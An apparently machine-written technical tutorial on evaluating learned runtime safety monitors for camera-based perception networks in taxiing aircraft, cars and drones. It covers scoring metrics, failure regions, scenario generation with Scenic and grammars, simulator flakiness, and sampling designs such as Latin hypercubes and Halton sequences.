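# Finding the conditions in which machine learning safety monitors fail

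## Learned safety monitors and why average accuracy misleads

A learned safety monitor is a trained model that observes a system while it runs and warns of a likely error or safety violation. Engineers add one when they cannot fully trust some part of the system, called the monitored component. This is most often a neural network that interprets camera images. Self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones depend on such networks for tasks that no conventional program does well, and testing cannot cover every condition they will meet. The network's own confidence is also a poor guide to whether its output is correct, because a network can be highly confident and wrong, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*.

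The monitor also learned from limited data, so it also fails sometimes, and its failures may cluster in certain conditions. For example, a monitor that catches 98% of dangers overall can miss close to half of them on cloudy afternoons, and the average will not show this. To find such conditions, engineers list the parameters that describe the operating conditions, run the system with many combinations of their values, score the monitor in each, and look for rules that describe where the scores are low.

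### An aircraft on a runway

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, built a monitor for an aircraft that taxies by camera. A neural network receives the camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline. A controller steers to bring that distance to zero. The safety requirement is that the aircraft stay within 5 metres of the line, so its safety at time t comes down to one number:

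y(t) = |actual distance from the centreline| − 5 m

A negative y means the aircraft is inside the limit, and zero or more means a violation. The method assumes the aircraft can measure its actual distance during operation, for instance by satellite positioning.

The monitor takes in the recent values of y, the network's recent distance estimates, and the scenario, which is the full set of operating conditions for that run (time of day, cloud cover, and the aircraft's starting offset and heading). It does not need the network's weights or training data, which companies often cannot get from the suppliers of such components. It forecasts y for each of the next three seconds, roughly the time a person needs to take over. The forecast is a probability distribution, and the warning rule uses its pessimistic end. Suppose the middle of the distribution puts the aircraft 4.1, 4.3 and 4.5 metres from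 the line over the next three seconds, while the 99.5th percentile puts it at 4.4, 4.8 and 5.2. The last of these gives y = +0.2, so the monitor warns, which it would not have done using the middle values. Using a more pessimistic percentile reduces missed violations but increases needless warnings.

When a monitor raises a warning, the system may block the network's output, switch to a slower but more trustworthy component, stop the aircraft or hand control to a person. The classic arrangement is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches control to a verified fallback when the system nears the edge of its safe envelope (*GURU*, 2026). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, adds that detection alone cannot prevent harm, and that a safe stop does not mean the task can resume. The whole arrangement is also limited by the quality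 of the monitor, and Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call limited monitor performance a major bottleneck even for monitors simple enough to verify formally.

### Unfamiliar inputs, component errors and dangers

The taxiing monitor predicts a violation by the whole system. So does the monitor in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026), which uses a learned probabilistic model of the system's behaviour to estimate the risk of an upcoming violation. The monitor in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) forecasts an aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and alerts the pilot according to a miss rate the user sets.

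Most research monitors have a narrower target. Some flag inputs unlike the monitored component's training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. They might compare an image's brightness with the range in the training images, or reconstruct the image and measure the error. Others flag likely errors by the component, using its internal activations, its confidence, or the consistency of its outputs between consecutive frames.

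In the runway example, these targets can easily occur separately. After rain, the tarmac shines as it never did in training, so the input is unfamiliar, but the network still estimates the distance correctly. On an ordinary dry morning, the network is wrong by two metres while the aircraft is close to the line, but the error creates no danger because the steering correction leaves the aircraft well inside the limit. If the steering jams, the aircraft can leave its lane even though every estimate is right. Sharifi and colleagues give a road example in which a car's network labels a horse-drawn carriage as a truck, but the car still keeps a safe distance.

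*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) made the first of these distinctions precise. If f(x) is the component's output on input x, the scope of f is the set of inputs on which f(x) is correct. A perfect error monitor accepts exactly the inputs in that scope, while a perfect unfamiliarity monitor accepts exactly the inputs that come from the training distribution. The scope changes with every new network. The set of familiar inputs depends only on the training data, and its boundary is vague. For example, one image classifier in the study was right on 93.7% of its original test images, and its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9% as the researchers raised the brightness in steps, but the data don't determine at which step the images stopped being familiar.

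Researchers nonetheless often test how well monitors detect unfamiliar data and treat the result as evidence of safety. To test how misleading this can be, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three standard image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar data: three with classes the network had never learned, three with altered image quality, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that make a network fail. They used two network designs, which gave 54 test cases. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a monitor that detected unfamiliar images perfectly and measure what share of the network's errors it caught. With new classes, its best case, the median share was below 93%. With altered images and attacks it did worse, and it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

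The 93% depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier is right on 93.7% of familiar images and necessarily wrong on novel ones. With 1,000 of each, a monitor that detects novel images perfectly catches 1,000 of 1,063 errors, or 94%. With only 100 novel images, it catches 100 of 163, or 61%. In a system that mostly meets familiar conditions, most errors may be on familiar images, where even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss them.

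The same study compared six real monitors, and their ranking changed with the test. A method that rejects inputs whose internal features fall outside boxes around the training data caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in this way when the test was detecting unfamiliar inputs. The authors conclude that researchers should score monitors on the component's errors and keep unfamiliar inputs in the test data. An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than chance at detecting unfamiliar images. On familiar images, each monitor cancelled so many correct answers that the combined system did worse than the classifier alone. The classifier was small and old-fashioned, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

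### Misses, false alarms and what they cost

A miss is a danger that the monitor does not warn about. A false alarm is a warning when there is no danger. What counts as a danger depends on the monitor's target. For the taxiing monitor, it is a violation of the 5-metre limit, and for an error monitor, it is a wrong output. Recall R is the share of dangers that the monitor warns about, and precision P is the share of warnings that are correct.

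Plain accuracy, the share of all moments that the monitor classifies correctly, is nearly useless when dangers are rare. If one moment in a hundred is dangerous, a monitor that never warns is 99% accurate. Sharifi and colleagues therefore use the F3 score:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

In counts, this score equals 10 × correct warnings / (10 × correct warnings + 9 × misses + false alarms), so one miss weighs as much as nine false alarms. A monitor with precision 0.5 and recall 0.9 scores 0.83, while one with precision 0.9 and recall 0.5 scores 0.52.

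None of these numbers says how much safer the system became or how much useful work it lost. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for that. Let S be the safety that results from running the system, and M its progress on its mission. Let f be the component alone, (f, m) the component with its monitor, and f* an ideal component that never errs. Averaged over operating conditions, each weighted by its likelihood:

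- Safety gain = average of S(f, m) − S(f)
- Residual hazard = average of S(f*) − S(f, m)
- Availability cost = average of M(f) − M(f, m)

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored component. In the simplest case, all component errors count as equally dangerous and all needless warnings as equally undesirable. Safety gain is then the share of all inputs on which the component makes an error and the monitor warns, residual hazard is the share on which the component makes an error and the monitor does not warn, and the third measure is the share on which the monitor rejects a correct output.

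Suppose the runway network processes 1,000 images and gets 200 wrong. The monitor warns on 150 of those errors and on 80 of the 800 correct outputs. Safety gain is 0.15, residual hazard is 0.05 and availability cost is 0.08. Dividing safety gain by the error rate gives recall (0.15 / 0.20 = 75%), and dividing availability cost by the share of correct outputs gives the false alarm rate (0.08 / 0.80 = 10%). Precision is 150 / 230, or 65%, and F3 is 0.74.

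The full definitions matter because the simple case can make a monitor look much better than it is. In a driving simulator, Guerin and colleagues had a pedestrian step out between parked cars, and ran the scene 53 times with different image faults such as smoke, sun glare and noise. The monitor stopped the car when image contrast fell too low or when detected objects appeared implausibly. It looked good when scored on the pedestrian detector's errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. When scored on accidents, it prevented half of them but cut the car's driving time by 80%. Part of that loss comes from the set-up, in which a single warning stopped the car for the rest of the run, and a 15% accident rate over 53 runs means only about eight accidents. Even so, a few false alarms per hundred images can eliminate most of the driving time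 when each one ends the trip. In a test on emergency landing for drones, a false alarm could itself be dangerous, because rejecting a safe landing site may leave the drone with a worse one.

### Three monitors for landing by camera

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured what different kinds of monitor contribute on the same task. The monitored component was a small object detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others from 79 runways it had not seen. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the test images, meaning that it missed the runway, outlined it too loosely or reported a runway that was not there.

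The first monitor applied rules for the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is specified to operate. It checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted approach. The second flagged unfamiliar images by their brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. The third flagged likely detector errors by comparing values near the detector's output with those from its correct detections in training. The last two columns of the table below were calculated from the published figures.

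| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 21% |
| Unfamiliar images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Detector errors | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 41% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors and rejected 41% of the images, and the detector had been right on three of every four images they rejected. Rejecting 41% of images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so the monitors were a small improvement on chance. Only the error monitor clearly beat chance on its own, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images. The operating-conditions monitor is meant to enforce the specification, so it may be worth having even if it finds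 few errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They also take the combined gain as evidence that the monitors complement one another, but three monitors with unrelated warnings would together reach about the same gain, roughly 0.10.

In a second experiment they degraded the same test images in five ways, at three strengths each. The unfamiliarity monitor now seemed far better, catching 82% of the detector's errors when the fifteen conditions were pooled. But in seven of the fifteen, safety gain and availability cost add up to 0.98 or more, which means that the monitor rejected almost every image, right or wrong. Under the weakest Gaussian noise it left no residual hazard, at an availability cost of 0.679. Under medium frosted blur, by contrast, the detector failed on 38.6% of images and the monitor caught only 16% of those failures,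 which an engineer who saw only the pooled 82% would have no reason to suspect. Presumably this blur leaves the four measured properties close to their normal range.

### What counts as a failure region

Medium frosted blur is a condition that someone can name, look for and act on. A failure region is such a describable part of the scenario space, the set of all combinations of values that the listed scenario parameters can take. Formally, let e(x) be the monitor's expected error in scenario x, for example its miss rate there, and let exposure be how often a condition occurs in real operation. A set R of scenarios is a failure region, for an error limit τ and a minimum exposure π, if

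E[e(x) | x in R] > τ and P(x in R) ≥ π

where both the average and the probability follow real exposure. When e is a miss rate, each scenario should also count in proportion to how often danger arises in it, because a monitor cannot miss a danger that never occurs.

Each condition rules out a trivial answer. Without the minimum exposure, any single missed danger would count as a region with a 100% miss rate. If R did not need a description, an analyst could define it as all the misses from anywhere in the space, which would reveal nothing about the next flight. Two analysts can still report different regions from the same data and both satisfy the definition, because adding scenarios the monitor handles well to a bad region makes it larger and vaguer but can keep its average miss rate above τ.

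Now suppose the taxiing monitor faces 10,000 dangerous cases and misses 200. Its miss rate is 2% and its recall 98%. Suppose too that 400 of the cases, or 4%, occur on afternoons with heavy cloud, and that the monitor misses 160 of them. The split is then:

| Dangerous cases | Number | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy afternoons | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| All other conditions | 9,600 | 40 | 0.4% |
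| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

With τ = 10% and π = 1% of dangerous cases, cloudy afternoons are a failure region and account for 80% of all misses. The monitor is almost a hundred times more likely to miss a danger on those afternoons than at other times. A pilot who relies on the 2% figure on such an afternoon underestimates the chance of a miss by a factor of twenty.

The overall figure also holds only for the mix of conditions that produced it. If the same aircraft operated at an airport where a quarter of the dangerous cases occurred on cloudy afternoons, and both miss rates stayed the same, the monitor would miss 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 0.4%, or about 10%, of all dangerous cases.

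## Building a scenario space and scoring the monitor in it

The cloudy-afternoon example started from known conditions and known misses. In practice, engineers have to generate this data themselves, using a monitor, a simulator and a written description of where the system will operate. They build a table in which each row records one scenario's parameter values, what happened in the run, and what the monitor did. They derive the failure rules from this table, so a poor choice of parameter ranges or scores can create a failure region or hide one.

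### Choosing parameters and ranges

The parameters should come from the ODD, but the ODD is often vague. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. One recalled a requirement to collect data under "varying weather conditions" and asked what it meant. Five had trouble defining the metrics and limits that a runtime monitor should check. To make "varying weather" usable, someone has to decide which properties of the weather vary, in what units and between which limits.

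Engineers can only vary the parameters that the simulator lets them set. Sharifi and colleagues took their four parameters from the controls of the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They could not make the weather change during a run, so each scenario has fixed weather. They consider this reasonable because every run lasts less than four minutes. The choice of parameters also limits the rules, which cannot include a condition that was left out. A parameter is more useful if the aircraft can measure it in operation, since a pilot cannot act on a rule about a condition that nobody can observe.

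The ranges depend on the safety requirement. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, studied a similar taxiing aircraft that could start up to 8 metres from the centreline. Their requirement gives the aircraft ten seconds to come within 2.5 metres, so starting 8 metres away is a fair test. Under the running example's 5-metre limit, the same start would violate the requirement before the aircraft moved, and the table would fill with dangers that any monitor can detect.

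Even a short list of parameters gives a large space. Torfah and colleagues count 6,144 combinations from 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 rain levels, 8 starting positions and the presence or absence of skid marks. At 200 seconds per run, the average in Sharifi and colleagues' study, one run of each would take 341 hours of simulated time. Engineers therefore usually run a sample of the combinations.

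### Writing the space as a program

Scenic is a programming language for describing such spaces. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenarios, and each execution draws one of them for the simulator to run. A simplified program for the taxiing aircraft could look like this:

```
model scenic.simulators.xplane.model

param hour  = Range(6, 18)
param cloud = Uniform(0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)             # 0 = clear sky
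param rain  = Discrete({0: 2, Range(0.25, 1): 1})   # dry 2 times in 3

require globalParameters.rain == 0 or globalParameters.cloud >= 3

ego = new Plane at (Range(-4, 4), Range(0, 2000)),
    facing Range(-10, 10) deg
```

The last statement places the aircraft up to 4 metres either side of the centreline, anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway, and turns it by up to 10 degrees. The `require` line excludes rain from a clear or nearly clear sky. Scenic discards any draw that breaks this condition and draws again.

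Excluding wet scenarios with too little cloud lowers the share of wet scenarios from one third to one fifth. The exclusion removes half of the wet draws and none of the dry ones, so the wet share becomes (1/6) / (5/6). An engineer who averaged the monitor's score over the table would then give rain less weight than the program appears to. Torfah and colleagues avoid this by drawing cloud and rain as a pair, which keeps rain at exactly one third.

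Road scenarios need more components. One program in *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) picks any four-way intersection on the map, sends two cars through it, and draws their speeds, the braking force and the safety distance from ranges.

### Grammars and validity filters

A grammar is another way to define the space, and it makes it easy to vary which elements a scenario contains as well as their values. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use one in their REAL framework, which they demonstrate on a car that brakes for pedestrians. Their top rule builds every scenario from an actor, an environment and a behaviour. Further rules, simplified here, expand each part:

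```
<scenario>    ::= <actor> <environment> <behaviour>
<actor>       ::= adult | child
<environment> ::= clear | fog <density>
<behaviour>   ::= cross <direction> at <distance>
```

An evolutionary algorithm encodes each scenario as a list of numbers that select among these options. It then recombines and alters the lists that led to collisions, late braking or needless braking. Every scenario it produces follows the grammar, but some are still unreasonable, such as fog so dense that nobody would expect the car to drive. REAL therefore applies a validity filter Φ, which encodes physical plausibility and the limits of the ODD. A failure in scenario θ counts only if

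the run in θ violates the requirement, and Φ(θ) is true.

Bennaceur and colleagues call the remaining failures spurious. In fog at 50% density, the car's detector consistently missed children over five runs. They count this failure as valid because a deployed car could plausibly encounter such fog, but they treat extreme fog as a sign that the operational design domain (ODD) needs a clearer limit.

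The position of the limit determines whether a failure counts, so a team that sets it after seeing the results can choose a limit that excludes its failures. Fixing Φ before the first run is safer. The filter should also remove invalid scenarios in which nothing went wrong. Suppose 40 of 200 scenarios are invalid, and 15 of the 30 failures occur in them. Filtering only the failures gives a failure rate of 15/200, or 7.5%, while filtering all scenarios gives 15/160, or 9.4%.

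Filtering also assumes that something else protects the system outside the ODD. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which evaluates a driving monitor, explicitly assumes that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves the ODD.

### Establishing what really happened

To score a warning, engineers need to know whether danger followed. A simulator helps because it records the exact position of every object. Engineers cut each run into overlapping windows of the data that the monitor receives, and label each window by what happens next. Sharifi and colleagues label a window dangerous if the aircraft reaches the 5-metre limit within the following three seconds.

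Which events count as dangerous depends on the definition. Torfah and colleagues label a window safe if the requirement holds in at least eight of the ten time steps that follow a five-step horizon. A one-second excursion is a danger under the three-second rule but can be harmless under theirs. Severity also depends on the definition. Chang and colleagues score a car's violations of its safe distance by the largest one in the run, and consider the sum as an alternative. If one car comes 3 metres too close for a single time step and another comes half a metre too close for 20 steps, the first car did worse by the maximum (3 against 0.5) and the second did worse by the sum (10 against 3).

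When a monitor intervenes, it becomes harder to establish what would have happened otherwise. If it stops the aircraft, nobody sees whether the aircraft would have left its lane, so a correct warning looks the same as a false alarm. Misses remain visible, but they aren't enough to calculate recall or precision. In simulation, evaluators can avoid this problem by recording the warnings without letting the system act on them. A second run from the same starting conditions, with the monitor connected, then shows what the intervention changes. Guerin and colleagues made this comparison for their pedestrian scene, assuming for simplicity that the car stops instantly.

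### Scoring each scenario

The simplest score for a scenario pools all its windows. The invented runs below, each with 40 windows, show where this causes trouble.

| Run | Dangerous windows | Correct warnings | False alarms | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 37 | 1 | 97% | 0.97 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.53 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0 |

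Recall is undefined in C and D because there was no danger to detect. The count form of F3 gives D a zero, the same score as a run in which the monitor missed every danger, although D contains only one false alarm. Runs without danger are common. In 48% of Sharifi and colleagues' scenarios, there was no centreline violation in the part of the run used for testing. If engineers drop such runs, the table covers only conditions in which danger arose and omits the false alarms from all the others. Engineers can avoid this by scoring misses and false alarms in separate columns and leaving the miss column blank where there was no danger.

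Run B's score is very uncertain. A monitor that catches 90% of dangers will catch all five in a set of five independent dangers 59% of the time, and will score 80% or less the rest of the time. It is therefore better to store the counts and add them up over a group of scenarios than to average the percentages. If a monitor misses the only danger in one run and catches all 39 in another, its average recall is 50%, even though it caught 39 of the 40 dangers.

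Long violations distort the window score in the opposite direction. Sharifi and colleagues report that in many runs the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one. Their published counts work out to about 49,000 dangerous windows in some 1,040 runs, or 47 per run. The test part averages about 40 seconds, so violations apparently lasted for most of it when they occurred. The monitor receives the aircraft's recent distance from the line, so it can predict most of these dangerous windows by assuming that nothing will change. Its recall of nearly 100% is therefore weak evidence of how often it warns before the aircraft first crosses the limit.

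Each run is scored on its first crossing into failure. It counts as a success if the monitor warned at least three seconds before the crossing, and as a miss otherwise. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* describes a related precaution, ending the simulated run at the moment of failure. Each run now supplies one yes-or-no result instead of dozens of windows, but those windows were so alike that they held much less information than their number suggests. False alarms also look different when counted by run. If 1% of windows produce a false alarm, a run of 200 independent windows has an 87% chance of at least one. In practice false alarms come in clusters, so the true figure would be lower.

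Sharifi and colleagues trained the monitor on the first 80% of each run and tested it on the last 20%, so it had already seen every scenario in their table during training. Its scores in new scenarios could be lower. Holding out whole runs would test this.

### When the same scenario gives different results

Running a scenario twice in the same simulator can produce different outcomes. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) documents significant variation in the driving simulator CARLA between runs with identical starting conditions and events. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues later found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky, meaning that their result could change on repetition. The share varies with the set-up, and in *Machine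 Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) it was between 1% and 5%, depending on what counted as a failed test.

Physics calculations, image rendering and the timing of parallel processes can cause such variation, as *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains. The tested system itself can also be random, for example when a generative model chooses a robot's actions.

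A single run can therefore mislabel a scenario. If the aircraft leaves its lane in 30% of repetitions, a single run has a 70% chance of showing no danger. Even after five safe runs in a row, the violation rate could be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

It doesn't follow that every scenario needs many runs. Suppose engineers want the average score in one part of the space and can afford N runs, with r runs per scenario. Let σ_b² be the variance of the expected score between scenarios and σ_w² the variance between repetitions of the same scenario. If scenarios and repetitions are independent, the variance of the average is

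(r σ_b² + σ_w²) / N

which is smallest at r = 1. For the average over a region, new scenarios are worth more than repetitions. Repetitions are needed to judge an individual scenario, or to estimate σ_w² and so learn how much of the variation in the table no rule could explain. Repeating a random subset of the scenarios is enough for the second purpose.

### When simulators disagree

A simulator can also produce the same wrong result every time. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car left its lane in BeamNG and Donkey but not in Udacity.

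MultiSim searches for roads on which a driving system fails in two simulators at once. Each road is described by ten numbers, the angles and lengths of its five segments. The car fails if it strays more than 2.2 metres from the lane centre. The researchers tested three driving systems: DAVE-2, a convolutional network; ViT, a vision transformer; and TCP, which combines the camera image with a planned path. To check the failures, they grouped the roads by curvature and number of turns, took three failing roads from each group, and ran each one five times in a simulator that the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if the car failed all five times.

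On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, versus 65% for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then compares the results. For searches in a single simulator, whose failures had to recur in both of the other simulators to count as valid, the average was 47%. The five-out-of-five rule is strict, though, and would reject about two-thirds of roads that cause failure 80% of the time.

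The best pair of simulators depended on the driving system. BeamNG with Donkey gave 99% valid failures for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but about 26% for TCP. BeamNG with Udacity reached 80% for TCP. Sorokin and colleagues suspect that differences in vehicle dynamics and rendering are responsible, but did not establish this. They noticed that the car steers less sharply in Udacity than in the other two simulators.

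Running every road in two simulators takes a lot of computing time, so the researchers also trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether the simulators would disagree. The training data came from BeamNG and Donkey, with roughly equal numbers of agreements and disagreements, and ranged in size from 766 roads for TCP to 1,162 for ViT. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did best of five methods. MultiSim then skipped any road with a predicted probability of disagreement above 0.7. In the table below, F1 weighs precision and recall equally, and AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random disagreement above a random agreement.

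| Driving system | F1 | AUC | Valid failures per search, without and with classifier | Share of failures valid, without and with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 23.0, 25.3 | 98.5%, 92.9% |
| ViT | 0.74 | 0.81 | 15.5, 15.8 | 98.1%, 97.9% |
| TCP | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.1, 8.3 | 25.9%, 44.3% |

Sorokin and colleagues report an average improvement of about 38%. Nearly all of it comes from TCP, where the number of valid failures doubled. That difference could be due to chance, because each version had only six searches and their results varied widely. The classifier clearly works better than guessing, at least on data with as many disagreements as agreements.

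MultiSim tests driving systems, but disagreement between simulators also affects the table for a monitor. If one simulator shows a violation and another does not, the same warning is correct in one and a false alarm in the other. Discarding such scenarios would remove many of the close calls, which are the hardest cases for a monitor to judge. In Sorokin and colleagues' map, the predicted disagreements lie between the roads that cause failures and the roads that do not, where a small difference in physics is enough to change the result. It is better to keep these scenarios, record the aircraft's largest deviation in each simulator, and check whether a suspected failure region still appears when the disputed rows are left out.

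Even when two simulators agree, they may both be wrong. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so they may share errors. The study did not compare any of the three simulators with a real road.

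## Sampling the scenario space systematically

Once engineers have chosen the parameters, ranges and simulator, they must decide which scenarios to run. The simplest approach is to fix the whole list before the first run, whereas adaptive sampling uses early results to choose later scenarios. A fixed list lets engineers run the scenarios in parallel and avoids the bias towards failures that comes from searching for them.

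### Grids and random draws

A full grid runs every combination of a few chosen values for each parameter. Ten values for each of four parameters means 10,000 runs, or 556 hours of simulated time at 200 seconds each, and a fifth parameter with ten values would multiply that by ten. But neighbouring scenarios differ in only one parameter, so that parameter's effect is easy to see.

Those 10,000 runs include only ten times of day. If the times go from 8:00 to 18:00 in equal steps, the last two are 16:53 and 18:00. A monitor that fails only when low sun shines into the camera between 17:10 and 17:40 would pass every run. Owen (2026) states the general problem in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*: with r values per parameter, a slice of almost no volume can hold 1/r of all the points.

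With independent random sampling, engineers draw a new value of every parameter for each scenario, so 10,000 runs include 10,000 different times of day. The typical error of an average score is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs and N is the number of runs. This holds for any number of parameters, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. Engineers can stop at any point or add runs later, and the usual formulas for confidence intervals apply. However, random values cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. If engineers draw 100 times of day at random and divide the day into 100 equal bands, about 37 will be empty.

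### A Latin hypercube drawn by hand

Latin hypercube sampling removes those gaps for each parameter separately. McKay, Beckman and Conover (2000), in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, a reprint of a 1979 paper, described it for computer models that were too slow to run often. To draw N scenarios:

1. Cut each parameter's range into N equal bands.
2. Draw one random value from each band.
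3. Shuffle each parameter's list of values independently.
4. Build the first scenario from the first value in each list, the second from the second values, and so on.

For five taxiing scenarios with two parameters, the bands are two hours of the day and 20 points of cloud cover. Suppose the draws give the times 8:40, 11:10, 12:30, 15:20 and 17:00, and the cloud values 13%, 28%, 51%, 70% and 92%. With two parameters, shuffling one list is enough. One shuffle of the cloud values gives 70%, 13%, 92%, 28% and 51%, which puts the five scenarios here:

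| Cloud cover | 8–10 h | 10–12 h | 12–14 h | 14–16 h | 16–18 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | | | 12:30, 92% | | |
| 60–80% | 8:40, 70% | | | | |
| 40–60% | | | | | 17:00, 51% |
| 20–40% | | | | 15:20, 28% | |
| 0–20% | | 11:10, 13% | | | |

Every row and every column contains exactly one scenario, but no scenario falls after 14:00 with more than 60% cloud, where the monitor in the running example misses most dangers. Of the 120 possible shuffles, 36 (30%) leave that region empty. Five independent random draws would leave it empty 42% of the time.

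Some shuffles cover the space poorly. Lin and Tang (2022), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, show an example in which five runs lie roughly along a diagonal in two of the three parameters, with a correlation of −0.7, so a large part of the space has no scenarios. Such a sample also makes it hard to tell which of the two parameters caused a failure. The typical size of accidental correlation is 1/√(N−1), so it falls from 0.5 with five scenarios to 0.02 with the 1,996 that Sharifi and colleagues drew this way. But many combinations of parameter values remain untested even in a sample that large, because dividing each of four parameters' ranges into tenths gives 10,000 cells, and 1,996 scenarios must leave at least 8,004 of them empty.

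### How much a Latin hypercube gains

The gain in accuracy depends on whether the parameters act separately or in combination. Let σ² be the variance of the expected score between scenarios, and σ_j² the part of it that parameter j explains by itself. For large N, the variance of the average score is about

(σ² − Σ σ_j²) / N

while for independent draws it is σ²/N. Boschini and Gerosa (2026), in *Latin hypercube sampling to reduce the variance in Monte Carlo integration*, give this result along with a guarantee for any N: a Latin hypercube of N points is never less accurate than N − 1 independent draws. The most that engineers can lose is therefore the value of one run.

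Latin hypercube samples may also improve precision only slightly, because monitors often fail under combinations of conditions. Suppose the monitor misses 40% of dangers when the last fifth of the day coincides with the top fifth of the cloud range, and 0.4% elsewhere. Time and cloud each explain one sixth of the variance in miss rate between scenarios. The other two thirds come from their combination, which Latin hypercube sampling does not even out. It also does not reduce random variation within each scenario. With one danger per scenario, the variance of the estimated miss rate falls by only about 10%, so 1,000 Latin hypercube scenarios give the same precision as roughly 1,110 random ones.

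Published gains from the method range from large to almost none. McKay and colleagues ran a program that simulates a burst water pipe 16 times, varying four inputs, and repeated this 50 times. The standard deviation of the estimated mean pressure was about a quarter of that with random draws, which would need about 16 times as many runs to be as accurate. Boschini and Gerosa used about a million simulated signals to estimate how many black hole mergers detectors can pick up, and found only a marginal improvement that could be chance. They still recommend the method because drawing the sample takes almost no computation compared with running the simulations.

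A stricter version of Latin hypercube sampling also spreads every pair of parameters evenly. It starts from an orthogonal array, a table in which each pair of columns contains every combination of values equally often. The usual construction requires p² scenarios, where p is prime, and allows at most p + 1 parameters. With 25 scenarios and up to six parameters, each pair of parameters forms a 5 × 5 grid with one scenario in every cell. An ordinary Latin hypercube of 25 scenarios leaves any given cell empty 29% of the time. Some combinations of values across three or more parameters can still be missing from the stricter version.

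Both versions require choosing N in advance, since an extra scenario would break the pattern. They also assume that the parameters vary independently, but rain depends on cloud. Discarding the rows with rain from a clear sky would leave some bands of a Latin hypercube empty. It is better to sample cloud with the hypercube and then choose rain from the values that the cloud type allows.

### Low-discrepancy sequences

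Low-discrepancy sequences are designed to also fill regions defined by several parameters together evenly. The discrepancy of a sample is the largest difference, over all boxes in the space, between a box's share of the points and its share of the volume.

The Halton sequence does this by reversing digits. For the first parameter of run 5, the number 5 is 101 in base 2, and putting its digits in reverse order after the point gives 0.101, or 5/8. For the second parameter, 5 is 12 in base 3, which becomes 0.21, or 7/9. On the ranges used above, run 5 is at 14:15 with 78% cloud. The first five times are 13:00, 10:30, 15:30, 9:15 and 14:15, so each run falls in a gap left by the earlier ones. Further parameters use the bases 5, 7, 11 and so on. With two parameters, any 72 consecutive runs include exactly one in each cell of an 8 × 9 grid, as Owen explains.

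This works badly for later parameters. The tenth uses base 29 and the eleventh base 31, so in the first 28 runs both climb in small steps and are almost perfectly correlated. Engineers can assign the first positions to the parameters they expect to matter most, or apply a fixed permutation to the digits. The Sobol sequence avoids large bases by using base 2 for every parameter, but it works properly only when the sample size is a power of two. Owen warns that 1,000 points could be much worse than 1,024, and might even be worse than 512. Skipping the first points, keeping only every tenth, or discarding scenarios that fail a validity filter can also do harm.

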